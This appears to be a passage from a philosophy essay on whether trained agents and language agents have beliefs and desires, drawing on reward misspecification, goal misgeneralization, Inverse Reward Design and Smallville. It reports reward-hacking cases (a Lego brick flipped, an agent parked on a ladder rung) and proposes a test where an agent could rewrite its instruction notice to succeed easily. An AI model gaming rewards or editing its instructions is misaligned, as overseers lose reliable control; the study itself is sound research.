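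Even if the desire changes at each fork, the content of the states that work with it need not change. Someone who walks past a bakery may suddenly want bread, but the content of her belief about where the bakery is stays the same. One could also say that the agent always wants both things and that distance affects which one it pursues.

Having several goals helps success semantics. Suppose a state in the maze agent is active when the left passage is open, and that it sometimes helps the agent reach the cheese and sometimes the corner. The two trips have different success conditions, but both require the passage to be open. As with the walker's flask, each additional goal rules out some rival contents. The case for definite content is therefore stronger for the maze agent's states than for M.

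Several descriptions of the same goal are harder to deal with. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, so no series of tests will rule out every version. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness reflect how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. This seems too strong. The permeable wall did settle whether the agent's goal was to run to the wall or to run right, and a defender can accept that any remaining vagueness in the agent's goal makes its beliefs equally vague.

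### The circle again

The most serious difficulty is that we wanted to use the agent's learned goal to work out its beliefs, but we need to know some of its beliefs to work out the goal. If the CoinRun agent doesn't register that the coin is there, running past it isn't evidence that the agent doesn't want it. Langosco and colleagues say in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. If so, the agent may want the coin and wrongly believe that the coin is at the end of the level.

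One solution is to identify the beliefs independently. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity before it started to reason. The resulting maps had about 70% of squares correct. They then checked the model's moves against its map instead of the real grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

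But the probe learned which activity goes with which layout of the grid, so these maps get their content from a correlation rather than from the success of actions. If correlation is enough to determine what the model believes, success semantics isn't needed. The maps also may not guide the model's moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a different grid, its choices changed only if they made the replacement at every layer.

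Mini and colleagues had more success at changing what an agent does. About halfway through the maze network, they found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the position of the cheese. The network has 32,768 numbers at that point, and raising just one of them, in one of these channels, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. They also replaced the channels' activity with activity copied from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at 40% of forks when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and at 11% when it was in the same place.

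Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal. But the channels track where the cheese is and can be made to represent its location incorrectly, so they look at least as much like a belief. We could say that the experimenters changed where the agent wanted to go, or where it thought the cheese was. On the second description, the desire for cheese lies in how the rest of the network uses the channels.

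Separating the two requires a state that stays the same while the agent's information about its circumstances changes. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something like this in a language model that writes computer code. They gave the model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any of several words is a palindrome, and examined its attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text. The output of 122 heads indicated which task the model was about to begin, usually a few words or symbols in advance. They then copied this output into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language. The model carried out the original task up to 96% of the time, but in the new language.

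The copied output therefore determined what the model would do, while the new context supplied the information about how to do it. This output is much closer to a desire than the cheese channels are, and the experimenters could identify it without first deciding what the model believed about its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read from a network in this way, because very different networks can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. But finding out what a given agent wants only requires following the activity of a single network, which is easier than comparing the weights of separate ones.

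The more important limitation is that the coding model's goals came from its instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that it keeps rereading the prompt rather than carrying a goal forward from word to word. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read there, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. The CoinRun agent has no instructions to reread. Its tendency to run right is in its weights, which are the same at every moment, so there may be no passing state to copy. The same is true of the corridor agent. Copying M from one trial to another would make it go left whichever door was there, and this would happen whether it wanted the coin, the green door or nothing at all.

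## The designers' intentions as the standard of success

Since nothing inside the corridor agent shows whether it wants the coin, the green door or nothing at all, one could look to its designers, who wanted coins. On this view, an action succeeds when it achieves what the designers intended, and the reward function is their way of conveying that intention to a learner that can't understand them. M then means that a coin is on the left, even if the scoring program wrongly rewards a washer.

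The view gives the word "wrongly" a meaning. A reward function can be faulty only if it was supposed to reward something, and the designers' intentions determine what that was. If, in line with the arguments from reinforcement, the agent simply desires the number, then a number sent by a broken scale satisfies that desire as well as any other.

### Knots, drinks machines and genes

Suppose someone ties a knot in her handkerchief to remind herself to buy milk. The knot means "buy milk" only because she tied it for that purpose, and a similar knot that formed in the wash would mean nothing. Philosophers call meaning that is assigned in this way derived content. Her memory that the milk has run out seems to have original content, because it is about milk although nobody assigned it that meaning. If the designers' intentions determine what M means, M's content is also derived.

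This may not rule M out as a belief, since Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that the distinction isn't as deep as it looks. One of his examples is a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. If the owners then ship the machine to Panama to detect a local coin of the same size and weight, the state is correct when someone inserts that coin and a mistake when someone inserts a quarter. Dennett thought there was no further fact about what the state really means.

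In another of Dennett's examples, a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has himself frozen inside a robot, which must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. He can't foresee everything it will face, so he designs it to form its own plans. If the robot's content is merely derived from his purposes, then ours is merely derived from natural selection, which shaped us as vehicles for preserving genes and had no intentions. Dennett accepted that human content is derived in this way and concluded that derived content can be real.

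This removes one objection to the designers' view, but the comparison with evolution also counts against it. A woman who uses contraception isn't making a mistake about what she wants, even though natural selection favoured her desires because they tended to produce children. We judge her success by her own aims, not by what shaped them. If the robot came to prefer exploring to guarding its passenger, it would be failing him but might still get what it wanted. The designers' intentions are most plausible as the standard for artefacts with no aims of their own, such as the drinks machine, and these are the artefacts least likely to have beliefs.

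### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob. Bob maximises whatever reward she gives him. They distinguish what the task is from how Alice can express it to Bob, and they suggest treating reward as a way of expressing it. Alice may even define the task in terms of things Bob can't perceive or represent.

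They then ask whether she can always find a reward that expresses her task. They consider only Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, and perhaps the state that follows. No such reward can express the task of turning the same way at two junctions, and the same is true of some less demanding tasks. Suppose Bob goes through two corridors, and the second is the same whichever door he opened in the first. Alice wants him to open at least one green door and is otherwise indifferent. Green-green, green-red and red-green must therefore receive the same total reward. Green-green and green-red differ only in the second corridor, so both doors there must give the same reward. Green-green and red-green differ only in the first corridor, so both doors there must also give the same reward. Red-red must then receive the same total as the others, even though it fails Alice's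 task.

Alice could give a reward of 1 for each green door. The totals would be 2 for green-green, 1 for each mixed policy and 0 for red-red, so the unacceptable policy would come last. But Bob would learn to open two green doors every time, as if Alice preferred that to the mixed policies. The reward would be good enough for her purposes even though it misrepresented them.

Abel and colleagues found that such tasks are not rare. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly every condition included some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them, so Alice may need to know where Bob will be working before choosing a reward.

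*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that these limits on communication apply to rewards defined over the same states as the environment, so a scoring program that remembered Bob's first door could solve the problem in the example. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made up of several numbers can pick out any set of policies that involve no randomness. All these results assume that Alice's task is already definite.

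### Means mistaken for ends

A reward can also go wrong because people value things for different reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste and chooses them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, and a reward for vegetables would treat her means as her end.

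Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much damage a small error of this kind can do. The first state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The second gives a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay or move on. The third gives a large reward M (a number, unrelated to the corridor agent's state) and sends the agent back to the first.

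Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the first state and one in each of the others, so it earns (−1 + 100)/102, or 0.97, per step. Suppose the reward function is right except that it gives 5 for the second state instead of −1, because reaching that state is a sign of progress.

| Policy | Intended reward per step | Flawed reward per step |
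|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the second state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the flawed reward goes to the second state and stays there. By the designers' standard, no policy could do worse.

Such errors can arise when a reward model learns from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour will usually consider how things are likely to turn out afterwards. If r is the reward within a clip and V is the value of the state it ends in, the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is:

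σ(r(h) + V(end of h) − r(h′) − V(end of h′))

But the standard method leaves out V and, like direct preference optimization, assumes that only the difference in reward matters. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward will equal V plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data is unlimited. In that case, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, the agent then stays in the second state whenever M is more than about 1.01.

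They suggest this happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and they don't expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends exactly as they define.

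If we say that the agent on the ladder desires reward, it stays there because of a true belief that staying earns reward. If we say instead that it desires what the designers wanted, it stays because of a false belief that staying helps to finish the level. Only the second description makes the behaviour a failure, but it requires us to decide which of the designers' goals counts. The corridor agent's designers presumably wanted coins in order to spend them. If only their final goals matter, M means that there is something worth spending on the left, and M is false if the coin there has gone out of circulation.

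### A written reward as evidence of intent

An agent could try to work out what its designers meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for maps with dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that the robot might come across lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

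They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of the one she had in mind. Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βU)

U is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to understanding a speaker. If a speaker says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because she would probably have said "all" if they were.

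On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't rule out that its designers intended the penalty, and if it plans for the worst case, it avoids lava. In simulations, robots of this kind entered lava less often than robots that took their reward literally, even when they had no sensor that identified lava. They would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

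The same reasoning gives a less helpful result in the corridor. The designers wrote a reward for coins, but a reward for opening the green door would have led to the same behaviour in training. An agent that starts out thinking the two rewards equally likely to be the intended one will still think so afterwards. If the coin is then behind the red door, each door is worth 1 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other, so planning for the worst case gives no reason to choose either. The agent would do better to ask the designers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be an important next step.

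A designer may not always have a definite intention. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly. This is plausible for lava, since Alice would have ruled it out at once if anyone had mentioned it. But in harder cases, her answer might depend on how the question was worded. If so, her intentions don't determine what counts as success, and they can't determine what the robot believes either.

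A robot that reasons in this way represents what Alice wants, and this representation helps cause its actions. It is reasonable to say that the robot desires whatever she wants. Her intentions matter to the content of its beliefs because the robot itself is trying to satisfy them. The corridor agent represents nothing about its designers, so this argument doesn't extend to it.

### What the designers' intentions explain

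Suppose two teams build identical agents and train them in the same way. The first team wants coins. The second is testing the hinges on green doors and rewards the agent for coins only because coins are easy to weigh. If the designers' intentions fix content, M means that a coin is on the left in the first agent and that a green door is on the left in the second. But the agents will do the same thing in every corridor. We can use the difference in content to predict which team will be disappointed when the coin moves, but not where either agent will go. If the first team sells its agent to the second, M will immediately change its meaning, as the state of the drinks machine did.

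A defender can reply that the content of human thoughts also depends partly on things outside our heads, and that a theory of content should explain success as well as movement. On the coin reading, the truth of M explains why the first team gets its coins, but this success belongs to the team. The team's desire for coins caused the training rather than the turn to the left, so Whyte's principle can't pair that desire with M. Training might give M a function that doesn't depend on anybody's intentions, but a theory based on that function would be a different one.

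Sometimes it's also hard to find anyone whose intention the reward expresses. Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and the scores that best fit these choices are all equal, even though every rater prefers some answers to others. Developers can also use one language model to grade another's answers, or to write the code for a reward function that nobody reads closely. In an unusual case, such a reward may favour something that nobody intended it to favour.

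The developers still have some overall aim, such as making a helpful assistant, and that aim may be enough to justify calling a reward bad. But the aim is too general to give precise content to the many states inside a network. Someone can want a helpful assistant without having a view on whether a particular state should mean that an answer is clear or that it is complete.

### Whether a trained policy is a puppet

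A marionette could move in ways as complex as the behaviour of a person with beliefs and desires, but we don't think it has any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the explanation of each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They propose that a thing has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that same behaviour. This excludes characters in a novel whose author works out each of their actions. It also excludes Microsoft. If the company sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and will do so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. (If this is right, a company's intentions for its chatbot can't be the standard either, except as shorthand for those of its staff.)

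*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, calls this condition the "reality requirement" and concludes that language agents meet it, because no designer's beliefs about their specific outputs explain those outputs. The corridor agent meets it for the same reason, since a program scored its trips and nobody needed to think about any particular turn. A chatbot trained on human judgements also meets it, because the raters judged other answers, not the one it is now writing. A system that meets the requirement isn't a puppet, but it may still lack beliefs.

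A harder case is an agent whose programmer wrote the rule "go left when the green door is on the left" by hand. She had a belief about turns of this kind, but not about today's turn. If her general belief is enough to make the agent a puppet, then this agent is a puppet but a trained agent with the same inner workings is not. It seems better to reserve the term "puppet" for things that someone is controlling at the time, such as a robot under remote control.

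The requirement causes trouble for the designers' view. A person's intentions are clearly the standard of success when that person's thoughts explain each of a machine's movements, but such a machine has no beliefs for the standard to apply to. If a machine might have beliefs, we can explain what it does without the person's thoughts. This doesn't quite refute the view, because designers could set a general goal and leave the individual actions to the machine, as an employer does with an employee or a user does by typing an instruction. But the employee knows what the employer has asked for, and nobody told the corridor agent about coins.

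## Goals written in prompts

A user can tell a language model what to do. If the corridor agent could read, we could similarly post the instruction "Fetch the coin" at the entrance. Success semantics would then have a candidate desire with a written satisfaction condition, so we would know that fetching the coin fulfils it before we knew anything about what the agent believes.

### From a sentence to an action

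A language model by itself turns text into more text and retains nothing between requests. A language agent adds ordinary software that stores files for the model and calls it repeatedly. The standard example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, where an agent planned a Valentine's Day party. Each of the town's 25 inhabitants had a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals.

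As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the software records an inhabitant's observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream. The file soon grows very long, so the software has the model score each memory for importance and identify which ones are relevant. It also prompts the model for broader conclusions, such as what the inhabitant's relationships are like, and adds them to the file. Each day the model writes a plan, which it can revise as things happen. At each step, the software puts the description, the goals and the selected memories into one prompt, has the model choose what the character should do next, and carries out the answer in the town. It then adds the results to the memory stream and repeats the cycle.

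Suppose a prompt includes Isabella's goal of holding a party and her memory that Maria is at the café. The model might answer that Isabella should go to the café and invite Maria. If the memory had been that Maria was in the park, Isabella would go there instead, and with a different goal she might not look for Maria at all. Beliefs and desires are supposed to combine in this way.

This loop uses no reward, and the model's weights don't change while it runs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this as an advantage in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Engineers once tried to train a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, they could have asked for the red brick on top of the blue one. An instruction can also separate features that always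 occurred together in training. We could tell the agent in the yellow-line maze whether to go by colour or by shape. "Fetch the coin" and "Open the green door" are different instructions even if every coin so far has been behind a green door.

But an instruction is a good guide to what an agent wants only if the agent responds to it as an English speaker would. If the software swapped the words "red" and "green" before it passed instructions to the model, an agent whose file contained "Open the red door" would reliably open the green one. The meaning of the English words also presumably depends on what English speakers believe and want, so Whyte can't use written goals to get the reduction of content he wanted. We could still use them to learn what a particular agent desires.

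### Desires on most theories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent like those in Smallville has beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their best candidate for a belief that P is the sentence P in the agent's memory stream, and their best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence there telling the agent that it desires P.

If desires are dispositions to act, Isabella's many conversations about the party are good evidence that she wants it to happen. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and the Smallville agents consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. Interpretationism holds that an agent's beliefs and desires are those that together make best sense of its behaviour. This view also implies that Isabella wants the party, because little else connects those conversations.

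Most philosophers of mind probably think that a belief or desire is an inner representation with the right effects. Jerry Fodor requires that these states have meaning, cause behaviour, and interact roughly as common sense says beliefs and desires do. Many philosophers have wondered whether people think in an inner language. Smallville agents do so in English, and the sentences in their memory streams seem to meet all of Fodor's conditions.

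*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models from everyday practice. People readily explain what chatbots do in terms of beliefs and desires. The paper counts this as a reason to think chatbots have them, provided that we don't take beliefs and desires to require anything as demanding as consciousness. It allows that further evidence could defeat this reason.

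The exceptions are theories that require more than representation and action. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it, an agent without feelings has no desires. If the roles of belief and desire come from a scientific theory of the human mind, a language agent may be too unlike us to qualify. Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory is another exception, since the success of Isabella's party produces no learning signal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention in a footnote that desires might have to be related to reward-based learning in ways that language agents can't imitate. Anyone who accepts the reward theory therefore can't simply replace the reward with a written goal.

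### Butlin's reply

The philosopher Patrick Butlin replied in 2024 that representing a goal is not the same as desiring it. According to the slides from Sorbonne Université, he grants that the Smallville inhabitants are agents. For Butlin, an agent is something whose outputs we can explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value. It responds to information about its goals by changing in ways that make it more likely to take steps that lead to them. Memory and reflection allow the Smallville inhabitants to do this. Butlin also thinks their explicit goals bring them closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, whose goals are only implicit in a reward signal.

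But Radioman turns on radios without seeming to want them on, so Butlin adds two conditions. The first is that the agent must use the goal in practical reasoning, so that whatever selects its actions does its job badly if those actions don't serve the goal. Language models first learn a different job, predicting text. Suppose Isabella hears that the café has closed, and the model still sends her there because characters in such stories usually go to the café. This could be a good prediction of how the story continues.

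During training, a model might also have acquired the function of responding to goals in prompts with actions that serve them. Whether it has is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between models. The case is stronger for a model whose developers rewarded it for completing software tasks than for one that has only predicted text. The reward would then help to explain why a goal written in a prompt can work as a goal, though it wouldn't supply the goal itself.

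Butlin's second condition is that an agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. In people, many desires depend on a common system of reward signals, frustration leads us to give up some conflicting desires, and we can reflect on what we want. Smallville's designers wrote its inhabitants' goals into a file. An inhabitant with the goals of meeting everyone and avoiding all company might keep both indefinitely. The inhabitants reflect on their memories, but this doesn't revise their goals, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that the reflections can include general conclusions about the inhabitants' values. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats such reflection as a kind of metacognition that lets an agent improve itself, so an agent that used it to rewrite its goals might come closer to meeting Butlin's condition.

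The second condition seems too strong as a requirement on all desires. Some pregnant women crave chalk, and they do want it, even if the craving has little to do with anything else they care about. Butlin could reply that such cravings are exceptions in a mind whose desires mostly fit together, and so don't show that an agent with only isolated goals has desires.

But the dispute is about the kind of desire that would make it good for an agent to get what it wants, and Whyte's principle requires only a state that has a satisfaction condition and combines with beliefs to cause actions. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* gives a similar account of desire as an example of how philosophers define mental states by their functions. On that account, part of the function of a desire is to combine with beliefs to motivate action. So a written goal could fail Butlin's second condition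 and still help fix what an agent believes. Failing the first would be more serious, because the goal and the memories would then not work together to produce actions that serve the goal.

### Somebody else's desire

The model behind Isabella might also represent her desire for a party without having that desire itself. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained to predict text does better if it infers what the writer probably believes and wants. On this view, a prompt that describes Isabella's goal leads the model to represent a desire as hers, just as a reader of *Macbeth* represents Macbeth's desire for the crown.

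Such a representation can still guide a long series of actions. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that a system can achieve long-run goals even if the parts that do the work don't want to achieve them. A chess coach can tell a player the best move without caring who wins. If the model is like the coach, the desire may belong to the whole agent, including the memory file and the loop, because the whole agent keeps trying to hold the party.

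Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reality requirement excludes characters in a novel because the author thinks about each thing they do. The Smallville software prompts the model at every step for what Isabella should do. If the model's responses involve thoughts about her actions, she seems similar to a character in a novel, which is a difficulty for their view. The best reply is that the model is part of Isabella. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to her cerebral cortex, and nobody thinks a person is a puppet of her own cortex. That reply is convincing if the model serves only her, but less so when one model generates actions for all 25 inhabitants.

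Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-desire" to set aside the question of real desires. A system quasi-desires something if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it, whether or not it has one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that by this definition ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks that ELIZA and a modern model differ in more than degree, and that philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real desires.

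Quasi-desires are a problem for success semantics because we attribute them by interpreting behaviour, which we can do only if we also attribute quasi-beliefs. The perverse reading of Ramsey's chicken shows how easily we can then explain the same behaviour with a different quasi-desire by changing the quasi-belief to match. A written goal helps only because the text gives us some evidence about the desire that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

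That evidence would be less useful if the sentences in an agent's files meant nothing. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from what a model writes. If they are right, "Fetch the coin" has literal meaning because a person wrote it, but a model's note that the coin is on the left has no literal meaning. We then couldn't read the agent's beliefs off its memory file, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do. Success semantics could still give the note content, because under that theory content depends on when actions based on the note succeed, not on what anybody meant by it.

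Lederman and Mahowald take the opposite view of models' intentions in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Models sometimes invent a name and use it to refer to something, which a library doesn't do because it only stores other people's words. If interpretationism is true, this behavior is evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because such states explain it more easily than the details of the network do. How much weight we should give this evidence depends on how likely we think interpretationism is.

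### Whether the goals are stable

An agent whose goals shifted with every small change in wording would be too inconsistent for any of these theories. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They cite Shanahan and colleagues' observation that slight differences in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. Several things also shape a model's behaviour, including pretraining, later training, and the developer's and user's instructions, and it isn't clear how they rank. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that adding memory and tools doesn't solve such problems, and that we shouldn't presume language model agents can sustain coherent goals.

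There is evidence on the other side. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. In a 2024 study that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. They find coding agents more striking. These agents break a request into parts, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. This behavior is hard to describe without mentioning a goal that lasts as long as the task. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

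They suggest two ways to reconcile such competence with the differences between conversations. The first is that each conversation produces a new agent. An agent that starts in a conversation about chess wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poem that the same model wrote yesterday. This fits Chalmers's view that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation. The second is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour because users ask for different things.

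### Two readings of an instruction

These suggestions correspond to two readings of what "Fetch the coin" does to an agent. On the first, the instruction makes the agent want the coin. On the second, it makes the agent believe that someone has asked for the coin, and the agent already has a standing desire to comply with requests. A gardener whose employer asks for roses might come to want roses, or she might just want to do as she is asked. On the second reading, the agent wants the coin in a sense, but only as a way of complying.

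Suppose the corridor agent can read. It sees the notice, has a note in its memory that the coin is on the left, and goes left. On the first reading, going left fulfils its desire if the coin is on the left. On the second, somebody must also have asked for the coin. The condition about location belongs to the note, and the condition about the request belongs to a further belief, which may be false. The note therefore has the same content on both readings, at least if the desire to comply also combines with other requests that depend on where the coin is.

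Some failures look the same on both readings and others don't:

| What happens | The agent desires the coin | The agent desires to comply |
|---|---|---|
| It goes left and finds a washer | False belief about the coin; desire unfulfilled | False belief about the coin; desire unfulfilled |
| It misreads "comb" as "coin" and fetches the coin | Desire fulfilled | False belief about the request; desire unfulfilled |
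| It brings a painted washer and the user is delighted | Desire unfulfilled | Desire unfulfilled, unless complying just means pleasing the user |

Refusals slightly favour the view that an agent has a desire to comply with instructions over the view that each instruction creates a desire. Suppose an agent is told to take a coin that belongs to a visitor, and it refuses. If it desires to comply, it may understand the request but have a stronger desire not to steal. If instructions create desires, either this one created a desire for the coin that was weaker than some other desire, or it created none. In the second case, something in the agent must have taken in the request and rejected it before it became a desire, which is already much like having a belief about what somebody asked for. But whatever screens requests needn't contain a desire to comply, since it could be a habit of ignoring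 certain kinds of request.

The two readings also differ when instructions conflict. Suppose the developer has told the agent never to open the red door, the user tells it to fetch the coin, and the coin is behind the red door. On the first reading, the agent has two conflicting desires and acts on the stronger. On the second, it has one desire, to comply, and needs a belief about whose request counts for more. Evidence that the user owns the building should therefore matter more to an agent that wants to comply than to one that has both desires. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that no clear ranking unifies the sources of a model's behaviour, the standing desire to comply may be less unified than the second reading suggests.

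### How to tell them apart

A good test would change only the facts about the request. Suppose the agent, on its way down the corridor, finds a dated record showing that a previous tenant put up the notice for a game that ended last year. An agent that wants to comply with its current user has no reason to continue, but one that wants the coin does. Telling the agent that nobody wants the coin any more would be a worse test, because someone who thinks the notice created a desire for the coin could say that this new sentence removes it. We should also ask the agent who put up the notice, since it might continue only because it didn't realize that the request wasn't from its current user.

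If it stops, a defender of the first reading might say that the notice created a desire for the coin that was conditional on somebody still wanting it. That reply makes the two readings hard to distinguish because it includes the second reading in the first.

We could also let the agent edit the notice. Suppose the coin is behind a locked door and a washer is within reach. An agent that wants only to do whatever the notice asks could change "coin" to "washer" and succeed easily. An agent that wants the coin has a reason to leave the notice alone, especially if it will read the notice again at the next step. So does an agent that wants to give the user what she asked for. This test can't separate those last two desires by itself, but it can distinguish a desire to satisfy a person from a desire to match a text.

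A third approach is to look inside the model for something that is active whatever the instruction is. If suppressing it left the model able to repeat the instruction but no longer inclined to follow it, it would be a candidate for the standing desire, though it might instead be the mechanism that turns instructions into desires. Waiting until the desire had formed before suppressing anything wouldn't rule this out for a model like the one Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, which keeps rereading its prompt, because the desire might form anew with every word. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more generally that studies of a network's internal workings can't by themselves sort its states into beliefs, desires and intentions, and that we should start from its behaviour.

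### The reward comes back

On the second reading, we still have to explain where the desire to comply came from. Pretraining may not lead a model to follow instructions consistently, because the training text is by and about people who ignore instructions as well as people who follow them. Developers use rewards to encourage consistent compliance. The Smallville agents, for example, rely on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback.

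One could test how much this matters by putting a model that has only been pretrained into the same loop. If it pursued written goals just as well, reward training could hardly be what makes those goals effective. The model might pursue them by representing the desires of a character, as Andreas's view suggests, in which case it would need no desire to comply.

If reward training did produce the standing desire, we still have to ask what it is a desire for. In training, following the words of a request, giving the user what she wanted, winning a rater's approval and earning a high score usually went together, as the coin, the green door and the reward did in the corridor. R is the state that the notice produces in the agent and that makes it set out for the coin.

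| What the standing desire is for | Content of R |
|---|---|
| To do what the words ask | The words ask for the coin |
| To give the user what she wants | The user wants the coin |
| To win approval | Fetching the coin will win approval |
| To earn reward | Fetching the coin will earn reward |

Suppose the user writes "coin" when she means "comb", and would be annoyed to get a coin. Then R is true on the first row and false on the second and third. On the last row, if the agent is no longer in training and nobody is giving out rewards, R is false even when she does want the coin.

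## Whether a reward that ended with training can fix a deployed model's beliefs

The same problem arises for M if the corridor agent wants reward. Once the designers have switched off the scoring program, M is false on every trip, even if the agent comes back with a coin. But someone who thinks that reward fixes content needn't accept this, because rewards during training could have given M a function, and through it a content, which M keeps after the rewards stop.

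The claim that past reward gave a state its function is different from the claim that the agent desires reward now. A history-based theory, on which a state's present content depends on how learning or selection produced it, directly supports only the claim about function.

### States that learning recruits

On Fred Dretske's theory, an inner state gets its content when learning recruits it to control behaviour. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Because that state correlates with red pellets, eating the tasty pellets strengthens its connection to pecking. The state then has the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske counted it as a belief that one is there. If a red bead later triggers the state, the belief is false.

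M fits this description, except that it varied with the green door's position as well as the coin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how Dretske met a similar problem in sea bacteria that avoid oxygen. Tiny internal magnets guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske's solution was to require a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state could not indicate just a fixed list of cues. The corridor agent has only one cue, the green door.

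Dretske also explained desire through learning. He held that a desire is for whatever result reinforces the agent's behaviour. After training ends, M keeps the function that learning gave it, but nothing reinforces the agent's behaviour, so it is hard to see what the agent's desire could be.

Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, makes the content of desires, too, depend on history. He holds that a thing's purpose is to do whatever led some past process to select things of its kind. A desire is satisfied by the effect for which evolution or learning selected it. He uses this account to complete success semantics, since it settles what satisfies a desire without relying on beliefs. It also rules out the perverse reading of Ramsey's chicken, on which the chicken wants poison, because a taste for poison would not have kept its ancestors alive.

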